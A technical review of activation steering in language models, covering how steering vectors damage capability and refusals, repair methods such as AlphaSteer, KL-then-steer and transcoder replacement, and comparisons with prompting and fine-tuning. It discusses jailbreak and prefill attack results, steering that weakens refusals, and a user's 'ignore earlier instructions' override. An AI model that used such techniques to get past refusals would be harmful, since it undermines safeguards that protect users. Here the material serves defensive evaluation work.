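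Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable result in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. They wanted a Llama 2 model to be warm without being sycophantic. Steering against sycophancy alone lowered the warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding a warmth vector raised it to 30.0, and their method raised it to 42.0 with the same reduction in sycophancy. They call the traits mostly decoupled, which is generous, because warmth remained 19.5 points below its original score.

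It is also doubtful that making the two vectors perpendicular caused the improvement. The method converts activations to coordinates in which the vectors are perpendicular, steers there, and converts them back. Under its formulas, adding to one coordinate and converting back is the same as adding the corresponding original vector, so the gain presumably comes from using different amounts of the two vectors.

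### Aiming at chosen features

The methods described so far protect behaviors the developer has thought of. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) try to limit side effects more broadly by building a vector that raises one chosen feature and few others.

To measure how steering changes the features in a model's writing, they first steered a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, ran the resulting text back through it without steering, and recorded how much each feature's average activation had changed. One feature was active on the names of months, but steering with that feature's direction made the model write the digits of years. Steering with a feature's direction therefore may not make the model write text that activates that feature.

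After repeating this with 50,000 vectors, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the changes y from the steering vector x:

y = xM + b

Column Mⱼ of the matrix M is the direction that most increases feature j, and b contains the changes that happen whichever vector is used. The new vector is

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

rescaled to length 1. The subtraction counteracts the changes that steering tends to cause in general. It doesn't hold every other feature constant, so a side effect specific to feature j could remain.

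Chalnev and colleagues compared methods on nine steering goals, including anger, weddings and London. An LLM judge rated behavior and coherence, and the researchers rescaled both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied them. At each method's best strength, the average product was 0.36 for the new vectors, 0.22 for CAA and 0.13 for the features' own directions. The new vectors did best on seven of the nine goals. Without London, where the difference was largest, the averages would be 0.34, 0.24 and 0.14.

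The experiment measured coherence over only 32 tokens. The models were not trained to follow instructions, and the researchers did not test effects on safety or capability. CAA sometimes did better in a larger Gemma model. The method can only target concepts that the autoencoder has learned as features.

*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) introduces a newer method that combines the few features whose activation differs most between texts with and without the behavior, and predicts that the resulting vector will be less entangled with unrelated attributes than a CAA vector. That is plausible, but *Look Before You Steer* (2026) argues that steering a feature also activates others with similar directions, so steering is never perfectly targeted. This spillover can be useful, since *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that deliberately including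 similar features improved steering.

Deleting features from an existing CAA vector because they look irrelevant is also risky. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) describes earlier work in which such deletions sometimes improved steering, but warns that breaking a steering vector directly into features can be misleading. A vector built from features needs the same refusal tests as any other. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, even a feature for ordinary grammar led Llama to give harmful answers.

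## Keeping unrelated inputs unchanged

A steering vector normally acts on every request, including ones unrelated to the steered behavior. Editing the vector can protect chosen behaviors, but it still changes the model's activations on everything else. Several methods aim to keep the model's answers to unrelated requests the same as they would be without steering. Some make the steering depend on the input, and others retrain the model so that steering has little effect on ordinary requests.

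### Deciding which requests to steer

The simplest approach is to classify each request and steer the model only on suspicious ones. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) tests this on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, steered toward refusing harmful requests. One classifier was Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model of about the same size. It labeled every question in MT-Bench, a test of helpful conversation, as safe, so steering could not affect the answers. But it flagged only 70% of the adversarial test requests and roughly doubled the memory needed. A small classifier that used the model's activations added almost no overhead, but it wrongly flagged 20% of the MT-Bench questions.

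A classifier can also fail on a whole subject. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier method, conditional activation steering, which adds a refusal vector when the cosine similarity between the activation and a learned "condition" vector falls below a threshold. With it, three models answered none of 200 mathematics problems correctly, although they had solved 79% to 96% of the easier half without steering. In Llama, most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused them. Running the classifier on a few dozen ordinary prompts from each subject would reveal such a failure before deployment.

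### A matrix that ignores harmless requests

AlphaSteer has no on/off switch. It multiplies the activation by a matrix Δ and adds the result:

h' = h + αΔh

Δh should be zero on harmless requests and equal to the refusal direction on harmful ones. Let the columns of a matrix H be the activations on a large set of harmless prompts. The first condition is then ΔH = 0, so every row of Δ must be perpendicular to all of those activations. The vectors with this property form the null space of H (strictly, its left null space).

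Suppose activations have three entries and every harmless one has the form (a, b, 0). The null space then consists of the vectors (0, 0, c), and a matrix that uses only the third entry gives zero on every harmless activation. A harmful activation such as (2, 1, 3) has a nonzero third entry, which the matrix can map to the refusal direction.

Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 harmless prompts. Instead of working with H directly, they find the null space of HHᵀ, a covariance matrix calculated without subtracting the mean. In Llama this matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, however many prompts there are. Its null space is the same because

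xᵀHHᵀx = ‖Hᵀx‖²

and the right side is zero only if x is perpendicular to every column of H. The eigenvectors of HHᵀ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the total squared length of the harmless activations along one of them. An eigenvalue of zero means that harmless activations never use that direction.

If the columns of U are the unused directions, P = UUᵀ keeps only the part of an activation that lies along them. The steering matrix is Δ = AP, and a regression on 2,000 harmful prompts finds A:

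minimize ‖APH_harmful − R‖² + λ‖AP‖²

Every column of R is the refusal direction, and the second term penalizes large entries. The solution has an explicit formula, so the calculation took only 90 seconds for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

The researchers disguised 100 harmful requests with seven attack methods and measured how often each model refused them. They also averaged four scores on ordinary tasks: compliance with harmless requests that sound harmful, quality of general answers, and performance on two mathematics tests.

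| Model | Attacks blocked: unsteered | Refusal vector on every request | AlphaSteer | Ordinary tasks: unsteered | Refusal vector on every request | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 48.0% | 100% | 91.9% | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 20.6% | 100% | 97.3% | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 24.7% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer blocked almost as many attacks as the plain refusal vector and lost at most 1.7 points on ordinary tasks. The two mathematics tests had only 100 questions each, so a change of a few points could be noise. The judge could label responses to attacks only as "reject" or "jailbreak", and it probably counted some broken text as a rejection. In one example, the plain refusal vector made Llama answer an encoded request with gibberish, yet the vector scored 100% against that type of attack.

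The right strength can be hard to find. Against one version of an attack that flips characters or words, AlphaSteer blocked 2% of requests in Llama at a strength of 0.4 and 99% at 0.5.

### Why the guarantee is only approximate

With 14,000 varied prompts and 4,096 dimensions, harmless activations may have some component in every direction. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero, so Δh is small but not zero even on the prompts they used. In Llama, treating 30% as zero worked about equally well. Treating 99% as zero blocked nearly every attack, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84% to 33%.

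New prompts add a further error, because they may use directions that the original prompts did not. Sheng and colleagues measured this with

coverage = ‖Qh‖² / ‖h‖²

where Q keeps the part of a new harmless activation that lies in the 40% of directions the original prompts used most. Coverage in Llama was between 0.959 and 0.993, depending on the layer. These values sound nearly perfect, but they refer to squared length. At a coverage of 0.959, the remaining part is about 20% as long as the whole activation, and Δ still acts on it. In the three-entry example, a new harmless activation of (2, 1, 0.6) would get a fifth of the push that (2, 1, 3) gets.

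Covering new prompts matters more than getting exactly zero on the ones used to compute Δ. When the researchers used only 1,000 harmless prompts, at least 3,096 of the 4,096 directions had to be unused, so Δ could give exactly zero on all of those prompts. But Llama's accuracy on GSM8K dropped to 46%, and it answered only 48% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 91% when they used all the prompts.

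Leaving out one subject did less harm. When the prompts included no mathematics, coverage of mathematics problems fell from 0.97 to 0.92, and the largest loss was 4 points, in Qwen on GSM8K. Harmless requests on different subjects evidently share many directions. A developer whose users write in other languages or submit long documents could first measure coverage on those inputs, without generating any text.

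AlphaSteer also depends on harmful and harmless requests having different activations, so it would be harder to apply to a trait such as warmth, which a developer may want in answers to all kinds of requests.

### Steering only tokens on one side of a boundary

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, decide whether to steer at each token. They used system prompts to make models hide their own mistakes or be dismissive of upset users, then steered the models back toward honesty or compassion. For each trait, they trained a classifier on activations from good and bad answers, which gave them a unit-length steering direction v and a boundary m. They project each token's activation h onto v to get ρ = h · v, and count the token as dishonest or dismissive if ρ is below m.

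They compared three methods:

- Steer-with-Fixed-Coefficient (SwFC) is ordinary steering at every token.
- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves each token below the boundary to a fixed target s, using h' = h + (s − ρ)v. The target is s = μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the good answers' positions.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) moves each token below the boundary in proportion to its distance from it, using h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v. With α = 1, the token lands at its mirror image on the other side.

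StTP and StMP both leave tokens above the boundary unchanged, but they move a token just below it by very different amounts. Suppose the boundary is 0, the good answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the strengths are those the researchers chose for honesty, 36 for StTP and 4 for StMP. StTP's target is then 10. A token at −0.1 moves by 10.1 under StTP and by 0.8 under StMP. A target 36 standard deviations above the mean is less extreme than it sounds, because the standard deviation is computed from averages over whole answers, which vary much less than single tokens do.

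The table gives the results for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The trait scores run from 0 to 100 and come from an LLM judge:

| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| SwFC | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| StTP | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| StMP | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

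StTP lowered MMLU scores by about 16 points under honesty steering but only 4 under compassion steering. Herbster and colleagues traced the larger drop to StTP's effect on ordinary text. In this model, activations on neutral prompts, including MMLU questions, lay near or below the honesty boundary, so StTP pushed many of them all the way to its distant target. StMP used the same boundary but barely moved activations close to it.

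The classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest answers, so nothing in its training ensured that neutral text would fall on the honest side. StTP also preserved capability under honesty steering in a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. To check for misplaced neutral text in advance, a developer can count how many tokens of ordinary text fall below the boundary.

The researchers conclude that uniform steering damages capability most, but their results support this for compassion and not for honesty. The three methods had fairly similar effects on compassion, while uniform steering lowered MMLU by about 7 points and the other two lowered it by about 4 and 0.1. Under honesty steering, StTP lowered MMLU more than uniform steering did, with almost the same honesty score. StMP lowered MMLU least, but it also raised honesty less, so part of its advantage there may come from weaker steering.

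This kind of damage can also be mistaken for successful steering. Herbster and colleagues had Llama models play Among Us, in which two impostors have to deceive the other players. Steering the impostors toward honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. Herbster and colleagues attribute the change to honesty, arguing that both methods leave capability intact. But the honesty vector had lowered this model's MMLU score by 16 points with StTP, so the impostors may also have played worse.

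Selective steering also helped in long conversations. Over ten turns with a distressed user, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% with uniform steering, but stayed stable with StMP.

### Training the model to tolerate steering

A developer can also change the model so that steering does less damage. Stickland and colleagues call their version KL-then-steer. They fine-tune the model while adding random steering vectors, and minimize

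KL( new model with steering ‖ original model without steering )

on ordinary requests. The vectors come from contrasts between concepts such as crime or anger and harmless ones such as tennis, at random strengths. Some training batches have no steering, which helps the model keep its normal abilities when the vector is off.

This training could teach the model to ignore steering altogether. Stickland and colleagues found that steering still worked on adversarial requests, probably because they look so different from the ordinary questions used in training.

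They tested the model on two kinds of attack. One used known jailbreak prompts, which are wordings designed to get around refusals. In the other, a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer and the model continues it. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10:

| Model | Steering strength | Jailbreak success | Prefill success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
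| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

The attack success rates at strength 0.75 are identical, so the damage can be compared fairly. Retraining recovered about a quarter of the lost MT-Bench score and did not harm the unsteered model. At strength 0.5, the retrained model scored 6.43, compared with 6.05 for the original. Slightly fewer jailbreaks and slightly more prefill attacks succeeded against the retrained model at that strength.

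The paper's abstract reports a better result, a 44% reduction in successful jailbreaks with almost no loss of helpfulness. Its conclusion attributes this to combining KL-then-steer with a second round of fine-tuning on examples of good and bad responses to harmful requests. In the paper's main table, however, the combination's best result is a success rate of 13.5%, a reduction of about a third. The second round of fine-tuning alone, without steering, reached 14.3%.

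The retrained model also did better than the original when both were steered with a vector for a different purpose, reducing sycophancy. It chose the user's suggested answer less often and the correct answer more often. One round of training may therefore work for several vectors. But retraining may not be necessary where a good classifier exists, since steering the original model only on requests that Llama Guard 2 flagged gave results comparable to KL-then-steer.

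### Replacing part of a layer

Yu and colleagues retrain a much smaller part of the model, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in the layer where they steer. An MLP processes each token's activation separately. They replace it with a transcoder, a wider network that does the same job using a small number of active features:

z = φ(xW₁ + b₁), y = zW₂ + b₂

Here x is the MLP's input, z holds the features, y is the output, and φ sets most features to zero. Steering changes only 256 features, out of 65,536 in the Gemma models and 131,072 in Llama. The idea is that the steered behavior and other behaviors will overlap less in these features than in the original activations.

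The method, supervised transcoder replacement, trains the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector, and the rest of the model stays fixed. The training has three goals of equal weight:

- With steering on, the model should prefer answers that accept correction, which is the steered behavior.
- With steering on, its responses to harmful requests should match those of the original unsteered model.
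- With steering off, its responses to all kinds of text should match the original model's.

The researchers then discard the temporary vector, freeze the transcoder and fit a new vector by any method they like. The new vector doesn't need its own protection objective.

They tested this with vectors fitted by gradient descent only to increase corrigibility. The harmful requests, the same ones as in their OPIUM test, came from three collections that they had not used in training:

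| Model | Attack success: unsteered original | Steered original | Steered replacement | Corrigibility: unsteered original | Steered original | Steered replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (4B) | 11.4% | 42.5% | 14.4% | 77.1% | 79.7% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 17.2% | 20.4% | 15.4% | 76.7% | 74.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3 (12B) | 10.9% | 35.0% | 12.9% | 73.2% | 82.0% | 84.1% |

The replacement also reduced attack success with CAA in all three models. With OPIUM, which already protects refusals when it fits the vector, the replacement gave large reductions only in the Gemma models.

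With steering off, the replacement model seems to have little effect on refusals, since attack success changed by less than 1 point in every model. But the unsteered replacement was more corrigible than the original, by 1.4 points in the smaller Gemma model, 2.5 in Llama and 5.0 in the larger Gemma model. It had therefore acquired part of the steered behavior, although it is supposed to behave normally with steering off.

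That shift also makes the steering look more effective than it was. In the larger Gemma model, turning steering on raised corrigibility by 8.9 points and attack success by 24.1 points in the original, compared with 5.9 and 1.8 points in the replacement. The replacement kept about two thirds of the steering effect with less than a tenth of the increase in attack success.

The smaller Gemma model provides weaker evidence, because steering the replacement raised corrigibility by only 1.1 points, compared with 2.6 for the original. If lost refusals grow with the square of the steering effect, as Wolf and colleagues argue for lost capability, the smaller effect alone would cut the damage to about a sixth of the original's. The measured damage was about a ninth. Both corrigibility gains are small enough to be quite uncertain.

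Yu and colleagues report no general capability benchmarks for the replacement, with steering on or off. Training it to match the original model on general text should help preserve capabilities, but GSM8K and MMLU scores with steering off would show whether the swap reduced knowledge or reasoning. They also trained it with only one steered behavior, so a developer may need a new transcoder for each behavior.

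### Steering only during fine-tuning

Preventative steering applies a vector only during fine-tuning, so the vector isn't present when people use the model. The developer adds a vector for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning the model on data that would otherwise teach it that trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights.

The method comes from 2025 work on persona vectors, which represent character traits and are built much like CAA vectors. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which training updates only small added weight matrices while the vector and the model's original weights stay fixed. Training on 4,681 examples of "evil" answers took about 15 minutes on one GPU.

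*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) notes that the vector is added only during training, so it can't disturb unrelated requests afterward. But weights that adapted to the vector may behave differently in other ways once it is removed.

The method's inventors reported little or no loss on MMLU, which led to a dispute online. One reader objected that, on the data for the "evil" trait, a coefficient of 1 lowered the trait score from about 90% to 50% but also MMLU from about 58% to 50%. Another suspected that the method would do more harm on ordinary training data, which has no bad trait for the vector to supply.

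In a preliminary test on ordinary data, the researchers trained a model on correct medical advice while adding the evil vector at a coefficient of 3. The model scored 72.3% on MMLU, compared with 68.8% after the same training without the vector and 72.4% before any training. Both trained versions made medical mistakes 4% of the time, down from 12%. This is reassuring for one vector and one dataset, but it doesn't explain the 8-point loss on the evil data. Chen and Arditi (2025) returned to side effects on benign data in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*.

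Later results suggest an 8-point loss is not typical. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination, with preventative steering at strengths from 0 to 3. For each model and trait, MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points across the strengths. They did not test the evil vector.

Refusals changed far more than MMLU did. The table shows the results for hallucination, with attack success measured on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

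| Model | Attack success, strength 0 | Attack success, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector was meant to prevent hallucination, but Llama still hallucinated in nearly all its answers, while its attack success rate fell by 39 points. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data weakens refusals and that steering counteracts this. Without steering, Llama's attack success rate was only 8% after training on the sycophancy data. But the researchers report neither attack success rates from before fine-tuning nor false refusal rates, so the steered models may have regained their normal refusals or may refuse too often.

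Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and the safety tests gave conflicting results. In Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests in XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the larger Qwen model, attack success on HarmBench did not change, but compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences in Llama may be noise, though noise is a less likely explanation for the 17-point rise in Qwen.

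## Comparing the damage with that of prompting and fine-tuning

Even a carefully repaired vector is a poor choice if adding a sentence to the prompt or fine-tuning the model would produce the same behavior with less damage. As with the repairs, the comparison is fair only when the methods have equally strong effects, and most studies don't meet that condition.

### Nineteen steering methods against a prompt

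*Does Steering Break Your Model?* has the broadest comparison, using an evaluation suite called SteerScope. The researchers tested 19 steering methods, two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The task was to work a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions, and they tried most methods on 500 concepts. An LLM judge scored how clearly the concept appeared, from 0 to 2.

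Of SteerScope's 15 metrics, one measures this effect and eleven measure side effects. The eleven cover relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, attack success and false refusals. (The other three concern new languages and training data.) The researchers combine the side effects into one number:

composite damage = (1/11) Σⱼ (unsteered scoreⱼ − steered scoreⱼ) / rangeⱼ

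The sign is reversed for metrics where a lower score is better. A value of 0.10 means the metrics got worse by an average of 10% of their range.

Damage generally rose with the strength of the effect. In both models, every steering method with a stronger effect than prompting also did more composite damage. Another language model wrote the prompts for this comparison, one for each concept.

A smaller test with 50 concepts shows some of the differences. All scores run from 0 to 2, and the table gives changes from the unsteered model on English instructions:

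| Method | Effect, 2B | Relevance lost, 2B | Fluency lost, 2B | Effect, 9B | Relevance lost, 9B | Fluency lost, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| One fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR (learned steering) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average-difference vector, much like CAA | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
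| LoRA (fine-tuning of small added matrices) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

A-PSR had a stronger effect than the written prompts but reduced relevance and fluency more. The average-difference vector did worse than the written prompts on every score. This fits the general pattern that methods trained by gradient descent had better trade-offs than vectors computed from activation statistics.

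The wording of the prompt also mattered. The fixed prompt included an instruction to mention the concept even if it made no sense, which the 9B model evidently followed. Steering that model with A-PSR had almost the same effect and reduced relevance less than half as much, so steering can do less damage than a badly worded prompt.

Fine-tuning was no safer than prompting. In the 9B model, both full fine-tuning and LoRA had weaker effects than prompting and damaged relevance and fluency more. In the 2B model, LoRA had a slightly stronger effect than prompting but reduced relevance nearly three times as much. These results are a weak basis for rejecting fine-tuning in general, because fine-tuning used only 72 examples of the desired behavior per concept, and the full fine-tuning results cover only 13 concepts in one model and 15 in the other. A developer with thousands of good examples might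 get much better results.

A-PSR also needs enough data to beat written prompts. With all 144 labeled examples per concept, it scored 1.18 in the 9B model on the harmonic mean of effect, relevance and fluency, and the prompts scored 1.03. In another test with 24 examples, it scored 0.91 and the prompts 1.06. The two tests used different settings, so the comparison between them is rough.

### How far the verdict depends on the weights

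Weighting all eleven side effects equally is debatable. If attack success rose by 33 percentage points and nothing else changed, the composite would be only 0.03, which few developers would accept as a measure of the damage.

The researchers therefore recalculated the composite with a million random sets of weights and checked whether, under each set, any other method had both a stronger effect and less damage than the written prompts. When every set of weights was equally likely, no other method did in 99.8% of draws for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model. This share was 100% for both models when the weights were close to equal, but dropped to 88.6% and 92.1% when a few metrics had most of the weight. The result is robust for someone who cares about many kinds of damage, but less so for someone who cares about only one or two.

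The test also covers the choice of ranges, since dividing a metric by a different range has the same effect as changing its weight. It doesn't cover the choice of metrics, and it is fairly easy to pass, since a method with a tiny effect and no damage could pass it. Passing means more for the written prompts because they had a substantial effect, but A-PSR's extra effect could still be worth the extra damage.

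### Weak steering and other languages

On MMLU, some vectors slightly raised the 2B model's accuracy at low strengths, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Because the gain depends on direction, the effects on different questions don't fully cancel, contrary to what Wolf and colleagues assume. The vectors may share some component that helps with exam questions, perhaps from the way the training examples were written. A developer could benefit from such a gain, but should first measure it on new questions.

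Damage was usually greater in other languages than in English. The researchers repeated the 50-concept test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, and compared each result with the unsteered model in the same language. Of the 13 methods with a large enough effect in the 2B model, 11 reduced relevance more than in English, and nine reduced fluency more. The average-difference vector's fluency loss rose from 0.26 to 0.58, although its effect hardly changed. The written prompts also reduced relevance more, but only by 0.20 points, and they barely reduced fluency. A steering strength chosen on English text may therefore be too high for people using other languages, even if the steered behavior looks the same.

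### Comparisons that aren't equal

Two other studies found much larger gaps between steering and prompting, but their sizes are misleading. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user types a request such as "be funny", and the tool finds sparse autoencoder features that distinguish funny from unfunny text and sets how much to change them.

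The researchers tried 14 such requests on 171 MMLU questions, with the models writing out their reasoning. An LLM judge scored behavior and coherence from 1 to 5:

| Method | Behavior, 8B | Coherence, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Behavior, 70B | Coherence, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Request in the prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.3% | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
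| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Accuracy was 20 points lower with steering than with prompting in the smaller Llama model, and 13.5 points lower in the larger one. But prompting barely changed the behavior, with a gain of 0.20 points in one model and 0.02 in the other. A more forceful prompt might have had a stronger effect and also done some damage. The researchers tested steering only at the tool's default strength, and a weaker setting might have kept part of the effect with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

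The damage varied widely between requests. In the 8B model, steering toward educational answers lowered accuracy from 66.1% to 24.7%, about the level of guessing, while steering toward concise answers lowered it only to 60.8%. Answers without a readable final choice counted as wrong, so some of the loss may come from unfinished or garbled text.

Sprejer and colleagues argue that the steering itself causes the damage, not the behavior it produces, because prompting for the same behavior was harmless. That argument is weak when the prompt hardly produced the behavior. The 8B model provides better evidence, because combining prompting with Auto Steer produced more of the behavior than Auto Steer alone and also gave higher accuracy. If being funny or emotional ruined the answers, the combination should have lowered accuracy further.

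Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering and prompting on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, while prompting averaged about 88 and 80. These averages cover all trials, including many with settings no developer would choose, such as strengths as high as 20, where coherence approached zero.

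Their scores for the behaviors themselves are more useful, because they suggest where a vector can compete with a prompt:

| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge. This is plausible, although the model presumably already contains facts about Marie Curie. A prompt that names her lets the model retrieve the facts each question requires, whereas a single steering vector pushes in the same direction for every question. The experiment also steered only layer 15, so another layer might work better for public figures. The paper lists fine-tuning among its methods but reports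 no results for it.

### Steering and prompting together

A developer can use more than one method. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used average-difference vectors to control the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries. They tested 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

In the smallest Llama model, the average sentiment of summaries was −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. Prompting for a positive summary raised it to 0.27, while steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. Steering therefore had a clearly larger effect than prompting only at strength 2, where quality is often poor. In a check of readability steering, an LLM judge's fluency score fell from 0.98 without steering to 0.93 at strength 1 and 0.45 at strength 2. Prompting had almost no effect on quality, and in larger models it controlled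 the summaries about as well as steering did.

Steering can also make a summary false while it still reads well. For a news article about Finnair's flights over Ukraine, the unsteered summary included criticism of the airline on social media. With steering toward positive sentiment at strength 1.5, the summary instead stated that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". A fluency test would not detect this error, so steered summaries need to be checked against the source.

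Adding a matching prompt allowed weaker steering. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, a steering strength of 0.5 with the prompt changed sentiment about as much as a strength of 1.5 without it. If damage grows with the square of the strength, as Wolf and colleagues argue for capability, the vector would do about a ninth as much damage at the lower strength.

Braun and colleagues conclude that combining steering with prompting offers the best balance of control and quality, but this holds only if the developer lowers the steering strength. Above a strength of 1, one Qwen model's summaries were worse with steering and a topic prompt than with steering alone. Similarly, in the Auto Steer results, adding a prompt without weakening the steering still left the 8B model with a coherence of 2.5.

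### Making steering work more like a prompt

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran the same answer through a model with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed some tokens' activations a great deal and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength to every token.

Their method learns how hard to push each token:

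h' = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Training adjusts w, b and v so that the steered model imitates the prompted one. A-PSR, the strongest steering method in the SteerScope comparison, does this at every layer. The approach compared well with prompting on two of three benchmarks. But its training examples come from prompting, so it is unlikely to produce a behavior that no prompt can.

A prompt sits at the start of the text and affects later tokens through attention. Prefix Steering, the method in *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), copies this by adding the steering vector only to a short span of tokens, which starts at the last token of the prompt and sometimes includes only that token.

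They also show when changing one token can replace adding another. An attention head's output is an average of the tokens' values, weighted by attention. Suppose an existing token has weight 1 and value 2, and an added prompt token would have weight 3 and value 6. Together they would contribute 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 20, with a total weight of 4. If the existing token were changed to have weight 4 and value 5, it would contribute the same amounts by itself, so the head's output would be identical. A suitable steering vector can make this change if the head allows the token's weight to change separately from its value. The proof covers a single layer with the rest of the context held fixed, so it doesn't show that steering can replace a prompt in a whole model.

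In experiments with four models and five tasks, Prefix Steering, which steers only a short run of tokens, often kept much of the effect of steering every token and preserved more capability. Its trade-off between steering effect and capability was competitive with that of prompting and sometimes better. SteerScope did not include Prefix Steering, so the method's impact on the wider set of side effects that SteerScope measured is unknown.

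### Where steering may be worth its cost

The clearest advantage of steering is continuous control. A developer can raise the steering strength α from 0.5 to 0.6, but can't strengthen a word like "slightly" in a prompt by a set amount. In the summaries, sentiment rose steadily with α. This is useful for applications that need an adjustable setting, provided that the whole range is safe to use.

Steering can also produce behaviors that are hard to elicit by prompting. Bas and Novak found that hallucination scores were more than 60 points higher with steering than with prompting. Researchers may want to induce such failures to test a detector. Steering can also help with small models, which often follow instructions badly. Asking the smallest Llama model to focus on a topic raised its topic score only from 0.14 to 0.16, while steering at strength 2 raised it to 0.25.

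Steering seems to work better for broad behaviors than for detailed ones. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested targets at three levels of detail and found that steering could match or beat prompting at the broadest level. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the combined score for average-difference vectors fell from 2.76 at the broadest level to 0.07 at the most detailed, while the score for a trained vector fell from 2.94 to 1.72. Prompting averaged around 3.0 across the three levels.

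A vector may also be harder for a user to override than an instruction, because a user can tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions but can't remove a vector by writing text. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) trained vectors to suppress a concept and found that they withstood prompt-based attacks that defeated instructions to suppress it. This helps developers who expect hostile users, but steering also often makes a model's refusals of harmful requests easier to overcome.

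### Gaps in the comparisons

The main comparisons measured how well a prompt works when nobody is trying to override it. They therefore leave out one of the best reasons to steer, which is that users may find steering harder to override. A useful test would give the same hostile users a prompted model and a steered one, then measure both the intended behavior and the attack success rate.

These studies also provide little evidence about the largest current models. SteerScope tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, and the other studies tested none above 70 billion. Braun and colleagues found that larger models tolerated steering better, but that prompting gained more from size than steering did. If prompting continues to gain more, the case for steering will weaken as models grow, but nobody has shown that this pattern continues.

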